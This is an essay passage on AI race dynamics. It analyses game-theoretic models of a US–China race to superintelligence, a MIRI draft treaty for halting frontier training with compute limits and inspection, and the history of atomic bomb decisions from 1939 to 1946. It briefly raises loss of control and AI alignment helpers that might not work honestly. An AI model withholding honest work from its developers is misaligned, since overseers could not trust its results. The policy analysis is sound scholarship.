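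Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would make preventive war less likely and an accident more likely. Even leaders who took the danger seriously might not stop development. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

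In Katzke and Futerman's example of this choice, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if it were confident that the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10%. Fear of the technology can therefore restrain a state, but only if the state fears what its rival will do less.

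### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. A treaty is much easier to keep in an assurance game because neither side gains by breaking it while the other complies.

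An example with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0, and mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each. Loss of control is worth −*K* to both, and its probability is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. A state that races alone wins unless it loses control. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

If one state races alone, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1*K* = 0.9 − 0.1*K*, and its restrained rival's is 0.9 × 0 − 0.1*K* = −0.1*K*. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15*K* = 0.425 − 0.15*K*.

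| *K* | Rival holds back: race | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival races: race | Rival races: hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.475 | −0.6 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −1.075 | −1.0 | Restraint is always best |

When *K* is 2, racing alone brings 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which beats the 0.5 from mutual restraint. When *K* is 6, it brings only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does the same. If the rival races anyway, joining in brings 0.425 − 0.9 = −0.475, slightly better than the −0.6 from standing by. When *K* is 10, joining in is worse than standing by, because the five percentage points it adds to the risk subtract 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while the chance of victory adds only 0.425. The prisoner's dilemma ends at *K* = 4, and above *K* = 8.5 restraint is best whatever the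 rival does.

*K* measures how much worse loss of control would be than losing the race. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction has a *K* of zero, and it will race. The perceived probability of losing control matters just as much. If leaders think the risk is a tenth as large, at 1% and 1.5%, they remain in a prisoner's dilemma until *K* reaches 49. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be a catastrophe and still race, because neither thinks it is likely.

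Katzke and Futerman reach the assurance game differently, by assuming that states want to survive and have no particular wish to dominate. If winning were worth only 0.5 in the illustration, the same as mutual restraint, a state would never gain by racing against a restrained rival, even if *K* were zero. Their assumption about motives is a strong one to make about either superpower. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake must fear the technology much more before it will hold back.

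### What the formal models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a model of this kind for AGI. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One is certain to build AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict.

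Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less. For example, when *A* is 1, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.25, the game changes from one to the other at *c* = 0.25.

In this model, restraint is never the best response to a racing rival, however large *c* is. One accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost, so the other might as well try to win. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers were more dangerous than one, as they are in the illustration above. Two racers probably would be more dangerous, since a country racing alone can stop to fix a problem without losing its lead.

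Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they fear punishment later. That threat is weaker here, because AGI ends the game. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. *C* is what a country earns from ordinary AI in each round when both are cautious, and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone.

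Suppose the term in square brackets is 0.1, so that the prize slightly outweighs the danger. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the payoff from caution must exceed the payoff from accelerating by only about 0.011 per round. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 0.1. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. But if the danger outweighs the prize, the term is negative, and restraint becomes easier as AGI gets closer.

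*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Repeated play can help in Abraham and colleagues' model but worsens the rivalry in Root's, so neither supports a general rule about whether rivals learn to cooperate over time.

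Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In their model, one state can be ahead, there is uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of victory. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none.

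The results depend on *C*, the harm from a catastrophe on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the model's formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if *C* is below the first threshold. Between the two, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and above the second, each will pause regardless. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, so anything that makes defeat more bearable makes a moratorium easier.

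An unequal race is closer to the situation in 2026. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides take the same precautions, it will pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if the laggard keeps going. The laggard will race until *C* reaches about 3.6. The leader gives up little by being cautious, because it will probably win anyway, whereas the laggard can catch up only by cutting corners. In this model, fear of the technology should restrain Washington before it restrains Beijing.

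In the model, however, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence with perfect safety and win, so its pause is not quite a halt. This makes pausing look safer than it would be. It also makes a moratorium look worse for the laggard, which would lose a slow race but keep its present position if all work stopped.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded after a British summit in 2023. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and most of their evidence predates 2025. But public fear makes a moratorium more likely only if it influences the people who choose the policy, and President Trump dismissed AI fears in September 2026.

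Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AGI development. Investment theory usually predicts that people wait when they are uncertain, yet both countries are spending more while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. The paper models this as a preemption game, in which each side fears that the other will move first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the "suicide region" as a zone where both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing. It argues that they will rationally ignore the danger, because they share the risk with everyone but would keep the prize for themselves if they won.

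That goes too far, because sharing a risk of extinction does not make it smaller. A state can reasonably disregard only the danger that its rival would create anyway. It still has to count the danger it adds by joining in, and in the illustration that added danger is enough to stop it from joining once *K* exceeds 8.5.

### Leading in order to be safe

Some people argue instead that if superintelligence is hard to control, the most careful country should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues quote the claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Under this plan, the United States would race ahead, then "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the critical moment to work on alignment. It could also use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

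The idea works in the illustration if the rival stays out of the race. When *K* is 6, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because it carries a 10% risk of losing control. Racing alone would be better if the leader could use its extra time to cut this risk to below about 7%.

The United States' short lead over China limits how long it could pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which is close to the lag that 80,000 Hours found in 2026. A longer lead would allow more time for safety work but also give China more reason to attack, so a lead small enough not to alarm a rival may be too small for a pause to be worthwhile.

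Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without unacceptable damage. An American monopoly might also empower a dictator in Washington. The plan also requires the American government to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

In 2026, calls to lead in AI are easier to find than plans to use that lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A month later Trump insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. Neither statement, as they quote it, includes the later slowdown that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on. In 2024 Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust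 military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman note, but by September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown.

A more basic objection is that good intentions do not make an AI system safe. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* The page argues that engineers do not understand their systems well enough to give them the right goals. Learning how would take a lot of trial and error, and the first serious error could leave no chance to try again. On this view, it makes no difference who wins the race. A government could worry about this without accepting the whole argument, but it would have to reject most of it to believe that a six-month lead was enough.

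The leader might use AI to do the alignment research and so get more done in six months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could rely on this. Early AGI might not be able to solve the problem, and a more capable system that could solve it would be more dangerous to build. The AI would also have to be trustworthy already, or its developers would need some way to get honest work out of it. Scher and colleagues concede that the approach might succeed if developers were much more cautious than the industry is today.

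### A plan for a halt

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed proposal for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and either could veto decisions by its technical body. The halt might last for decades. It would end only when researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse and the concentration of power.

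The draft would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that some models from 2025 already exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips.

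The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's results after five years with less than half a per cent of the computing power, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science but see no other way to keep the limits on chips effective.

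If a country broke the rules or refused to join, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The plan would also take both superpowers much further from neutrality than a subsidy or an export rule, since each would police its own scientists and let its main rival inspect its data centres.

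The usual objection is that nobody could verify such a deal. Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would accept enough monitoring, and warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier AI still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They think a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

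Epoch AI's figures on chip smuggling into China show how hard hidden chips could be to find. If China hid just 1% of the chips in the median estimate, or about 6,600 H100s, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in roughly two days. But a run a thousand times larger would take the same chips nearly five years, giving spies and informers a long time to notice it. Verification therefore seems more likely to prevent a secret attempt to reach the frontier than to enforce the draft's exact limits.

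Katzke and Futerman argue that verification need not be perfect. How good it must be depends on how much the two governments fear the technology. In the illustration, when *K* is 6, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do the same. When *K* is 8, the threshold falls to 6%. But when *K* is 2, each side would gain by cheating even if it knew the other was holding back, so inspectors would have to catch violations early enough for the other side to respond.

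Some past agreements failed because inspections revealed too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon is not already part of ordinary economic life. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. This was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because Claude, a commercial product, leads part of Anthropic's AI research, and an inspector might struggle to say where the product ended and the superintelligence project began. MIRI's draft largely avoids the problem by restricting all large training runs, but this requires both countries to give up more. Signing a treaty also does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which Abraham and colleagues cite as an example of rivals restraining themselves.

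Scher and colleagues regard the lack of political will as the greater obstacle. In 2025 they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a milder plan, which Axios' *First look* describes as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly, and would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. This would require less of each government at first, but both would have to keep restraining their companies as the systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

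## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945: how governments answered the same news

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. They published the result early in 1939, and physicists in several countries soon found that each split, or fission, released energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons might split further atoms and start a chain reaction, which could supply power if controlled and might make a bomb if not. The American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese governments could all learn this from the same journals at about the same time. Their responses therefore allow a fairly clean comparison of how states treat a dangerous technology before anyone has built it. The main complication is that all five were at war by the end of 1941, so each already had an enemy to fear.

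In 1939 there were good reasons to think a bomb was impractical. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and nobody could separate it in quantity from the almost identical uranium-238. Most physicists also assumed that the reaction would depend on slow neutrons, in which case the uranium would probably blow itself apart before much of it had split. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to build the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" (quoted in US Department of Energy, 2010).

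### Six thousand dollars

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. They imagined a clumsy bomb that a boat would carry into a port, according to the passage of the letter quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

Roosevelt was preoccupied with Europe and took more than two months to see Alexander Sachs, the economist who brought him the letter. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal on October 11 and worried about funding. Over breakfast the next day he agreed to explore the idea, because he would not risk letting Hitler alone have such a bomb.

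Roosevelt set up a Committee on Uranium, which met on October 21, 1939. In February 1940 it gave its first grant, $6,000, to Fermi's group at Columbia University. The Army and Navy, which had earlier turned the scientists away, each paid half. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, the committee met again in April and chose to proceed on a small scale, a step or two at a time. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

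Roosevelt had technically given up neutrality, since he was funding research because he feared a rival. But the $6,000 bought some information without committing him to anything, and it let him put off the real decision.

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the engineer organising American science for war, took over the committee. He stopped the publication of uranium research and approved more money for it, but it had to compete with work on radar and anti-submarine weapons. In 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the research would produce useful results if the United States soon entered the war. A panel under the physicist Arthur Compton answered on May 17 that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, and it discussed only slow neutrons. A second review on July 11 gave no assurance of immediate applications.

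### A pound of uranium

By then two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out why a bomb might be practical. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940 describes a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, in which fast neutrons would split the atoms. Most neutrons escape from a small lump before they hit anything, but in a larger one more of them split another atom on the way out. Above a certain size, the critical mass, the reaction grows explosively. A bomb would hold two pieces, each too small to explode, and bring them together quickly.

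Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about one pound, which an aircraft could easily carry, and the explosion at the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of dynamite. In an early version of the military argument, they reasoned that no shelter would protect a city, so the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They suspected that the likely civilian deaths would make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but they still wanted production to start at once. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, and Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had the bomb.

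They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the idea. But they believed a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice, so spies could fail to find a German project even if one existed.

The British government responded within weeks by setting up a group of scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to check the claim. Its members wrote that they began with "more skepticism than belief". In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It estimated that each bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee added that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, because no country would want to be without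 such a weapon.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 for one bomb | Cost of separating it |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | about 0.5 kg | "not prohibitive" |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | about 11 kg | £5 million (about $20 million) |
| Compton's panel, November 1941 | 2–100 kg | $50–100 million |
| Actual figures, 1945 | up to about 70 kg | about $1.2 billion |

The estimates that persuaded governments were much too optimistic. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds the memorandum's physics fundamentally sound but its estimate of the critical mass far too low. Frisch and Peierls had said that a larger critical mass would make the bomb harder to build. If they had known that the separation plants would cost more than a billion dollars, they might have had much more trouble getting anyone to listen in 1940.

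The British government was the first to take the bomb seriously, but it could not easily afford to build one during the war. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain pooled its work with that of the United States, and British scientists joined the Americans designing the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

### Roosevelt's decision in stages

Bush received a draft of the MAUD report days after the Academy's second discouraging review. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* gives two reasons why the draft changed his mind. It contained specific plans for a bomb, drawn up by scientists whom Bush, his deputy James Conant and the president all trusted. It also reminded the Americans that fission had been discovered in Germany and that the German government had set aside much of a leading physics institute for uranium research.

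Bush met with Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. The president told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but to come back before starting production. On November 6 Compton's panel largely confirmed the British findings. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) now advised that within a few years fission weapons might become the predominant factor in military action. A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

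Roosevelt returned the panel's report with a note that began "V. B. OK". The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates the note to January 19, 1942, although the physicist Cameron Reed has suggested that it may date from June 19 and refer to a different report. In June 1942 the Army took over the large-scale work, which became the Manhattan Project. On December 28, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million. The final bill exceeded $2 billion.

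The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that no single decision created the project, because each commitment made the next one easier. This makes it hard to say exactly when the United States decided to build the bomb. Roosevelt was exploring the idea in 1939 and was serious about it by October 1941, but he did not fund factories until the end of 1942.

### Why Germany chose rockets

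The German army took up uranium research before the American army did. Its Ordnance Office took charge of the work in September 1939, and a few dozen scientists studied reactors and ways to separate uranium isotopes. In December 1941, as the invasion of the Soviet Union faltered, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to be of use in the war. The office reviewed its project in February 1942, decided that the work could not affect the war's outcome, and passed it to a civilian research council.

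Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reviewed the project again at a meeting in June. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as decisive. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told the military delegation that he was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany dropped the idea. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the rocket programme at 2 billion marks and that of all wartime uranium research at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

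Historians agree that the Nazi state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required, but they disagree about the scientists' work. Mark Walker, a historian of German wartime physics, considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues argue that a German bomb programme never began. They point out that Heisenberg gave half a page of a 42-page report to a nuclear explosive, which he pictured as a runaway reactor, and that nobody in the project worked on fast neutrons in uranium-235. In their view, the main thing Germany lacked was an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

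The evidence about fast neutrons favours Popp and colleagues on the physics. But Walker shows that German leaders had at least heard of the possibility of a bomb, because in 1942 Heisenberg described uranium-235 and plutonium to them as explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". (Plutonium is a second bomb material, which reactors make from ordinary uranium.) They did not get an estimate of how big a bomb would be, what it would cost and when it would be ready. They believed a bomb was possible but distant, which gave them little reason to act in the middle of a war.

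After the war, some of the scientists said they had not wanted Hitler to have the bomb. Secret microphones recorded them discussing this in August 1945, when the British were holding them at Farm Hall, a country house. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker reports that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave this explanation and that a colleague, Erich Bagge, called it absurd. Heisenberg gave a more practical reason, saying they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to tell the government to employ 120,000 men on the project.

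That figure was close to the truth, since the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The German army was also right by its own test, since even the United States did not have a bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun in mid-1940 and everything had gone well. But in mid-1940 Germany had just defeated France in six weeks and saw no need for a new weapon.

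### Moscow waits for proof

The Soviet government probably first learned of the Allied bomb project from spies, who reported on British discussions of the MAUD report in 1941. It got another clue in 1942, when Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and saw that papers on fission had disappeared, along with the names of the people who used to write them. Bush had imposed this silence to protect the secret. Scientific Russia recounts that Flyorov inferred from it that the West had a secret weapons project, and wrote to Stalin.

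The Soviet State Committee of Defence's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, dated September 28, 1942, told the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The committee authorised a laboratory in February 1943, and the first ten people moved to Moscow under an order issued that August, according to Scientific Russia. The Wilson Center describes the programme as small. In September 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support.

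Stalin had the scientific case for a bomb and intelligence about a rival's project for about three years before making a large effort. He was fighting for his country's survival and may have doubted that the bomb would matter in that war. His policy changed on August 20, 1945, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, when the State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, after the superpowers had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control.

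Japan had good physicists and, by Popp and colleagues' count, two of the 14 cyclotrons (machines for studying atomic nuclei) operating in the world in 1939. Germany had none. The Japanese army sponsored a small project under Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo, and the navy sponsored another under Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto. Neither came close to building a weapon. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos by 1944 that Japan lacked the resources to make one. So Japan's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence that its leaders did not want one.

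### Racing a project that did not exist

Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German uranium research. As reported, Germany had a uranium project, leading scientists and access to heavy water. The Americans mistakenly assumed this meant Germany was trying to build a bomb.

Some people in Britain doubted this early on. Peierls read the German journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme, because its best physicists were still publishing on other subjects. According to Popp and colleagues, Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had edited. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British scientists learned this in the summer of 1943 and told the Americans, who did not accept it. *Did the Allies Know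 in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* acknowledges that there is little documentation for a stronger claim, that the British spy Paul Rosbaud reported the German decision in 1942.

The evidence suggested that Germany was behind in the race for a bomb, but an intelligence officer could explain it away. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, read a German paper that seemed remarkably backward and warned that it might be a deliberate deception. The Allies might lose the war if they wrongly assumed that Germany was behind, but would only waste money if they wrongly assumed that it was level. A government that reasons this way will keep racing until it has almost complete proof that its rival is not racing.

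Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to investigate German research. In November 1944, he found papers at the University of Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The project continued even though the discovery had removed its original purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. He resigned as soon as he learned that Germany had given up on building one, he explains in a passage reproduced in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

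By late 1944, the project no longer depended on the fear of a rival that had started it. Popp and colleagues attribute the decision to continue to the money already spent and the war with Japan. The leaders' aims had also changed before the news arrived. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum at Hyde Park, New York, that they might use the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration".

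Germany made the opposite mistake and underestimated its enemy's project. Popp and colleagues believe that German intelligence had no inkling of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, even though the plants eventually consumed almost 1% of American electricity and one contractor there interviewed some 400,000 people for construction jobs. Time reported Goudsmit's later testimony that top German physicists had thought such weapons were a century away and the Allies even further behind. Walker's account is less dismissive, since Heisenberg had argued for funding in 1942 by saying that the Americans were probably working on fission. Either way, Germany made no serious attempt to find or attack the largest weapons project in the world.

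### The attacks on heavy water

The Allies tried to sabotage what they believed was Germany's bomb project. In May 1940, the German army had chosen heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for its experimental reactors. The only large plant producing it was in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, and American bombers struck the site in November. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining stock to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing civilian passengers.

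The attacks fit the pattern that Hendrycks and his co-authors predict in MAIM, with covert action first and bombing later. They also support one objection to MAIM. According to HistoryNet, the Germans quickly rebuilt the plant after the early damage, which alarmed the Allies further.

Sabotage set back the German reactor, and Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, had only about 1,400 kg of heavy water. But the first American heavy-water reactor used 6,300 kg and was still too weak to make plutonium efficiently. At 180 kg a month, the best rate German chemists achieved in Norway, the plant would have needed almost three years to supply that much. The saboteurs were therefore delaying a research reactor in a country that had already decided against building a bomb.

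The attacks are weak evidence of what a state would do in peacetime. The Allies were already bombing German cities, so a raid on a factory in occupied territory carried no extra risk of starting a war. The attacks do show that a government already at war may attack a rival's project without knowing what it is for.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientists briefly considered a danger that would have threatened everyone, whoever won the war. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make atomic nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took this worry to Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos.

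Bethe was sceptical from the start. Emil Konopinski then calculated in detail how much energy fusion would add and how much the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were far greater, so the reaction would die out. Bethe later recalled, in an interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible".

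The worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere did not stop the project. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether it would destroy all life. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full analysis only in 1946. They found it unlikely that a self-sustaining reaction could start at any temperature, but called further work highly desirable.

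Hitler heard of a similar danger. Speer recalled that Heisenberg could not promise a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought that the earth under his rule might become a "glowing star". Nothing suggests that this decided German policy, and the army had already judged that a bomb would take too long.

Compton seems to have taken the danger most seriously. Years later he told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In terms of the previous section's game, he considered catastrophe far worse than losing. He still continued the work, because the calculation had reduced the estimated probability of catastrophe almost to zero.

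The episode is little guide to what a government would do if its scientists could not rule out a catastrophe. Konopinski could work from known physics, but no comparable calculation exists for loss of control of a superintelligence. The way the risk was checked is more instructive, because the people who assessed it were building the bomb and worked in secret, with no outside reviewers.

### How long governments took

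Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants 38 months after his breakfast with Sachs. For the first 21 months, American officials had no convincing estimate that a bomb could be small enough to use and ready soon enough to matter. Getting one was not especially difficult. Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days, and the MAUD Committee took 16 more months to turn their idea into an official report. Much of the American delay came from funding general uranium research before anyone had properly answered the question that mattered to the president, which was whether a usable bomb could be built in time.

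The United States spent the next 17 months checking the British figures, choosing among production methods and finding an organisation that could build factories. Pearl Harbor made this more urgent, but the Army took responsibility for the large-scale work only half a year later. Designing and building the bomb then took another 30 months. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually think of these 30 months and forget the three years before them.

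The history of the bomb supports the claim that great powers will not ignore a potentially decisive weapon, but only once they expect it to arrive in time. In 1941 and 1942, American and German officials both asked whether fission would affect the current war. A British estimate led the Americans to decide that it would, while the Germans, who had no such estimate, decided that it would not. Each government's fear of its rival had little to do with what the rival was doing. The United States raced against a German bomb project that did not exist, Germany overlooked an American project that employed over 100,000 people, and Stalin knew about the American project but gave his own scientists little support until Hiroshima.

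Stalin could wait safely because the American lead was not decisive. The Soviet Union survived the four years between Hiroshima and its own first bomb. A state that waited for a demonstration of superintelligence would need a similar interval, and if the military argument is right, it would not get one.

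## Plans to stop a rival's bomb, 1945–1969

After Hiroshima the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and had to decide what to do about other countries that wanted them. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised the Secretary of War that a rival could catch up within four years. Most officials later believed that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, but they expected the American monopoly to last longer than that. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably continue until 1956, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

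Over the next 25 years, American or Soviet leaders considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme three times: the Soviet programme in the late 1940s, and China's in the early 1960s and again in 1969. They never attacked, but they did not stay neutral.

### An offer to give up the bomb

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department then needed a proposal for the commission, and turned to a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer leading its technical advisers. The committee's March 1946 report started from the view that inspection alone would not work, because a country with its own uranium plants could always use them to make bombs.

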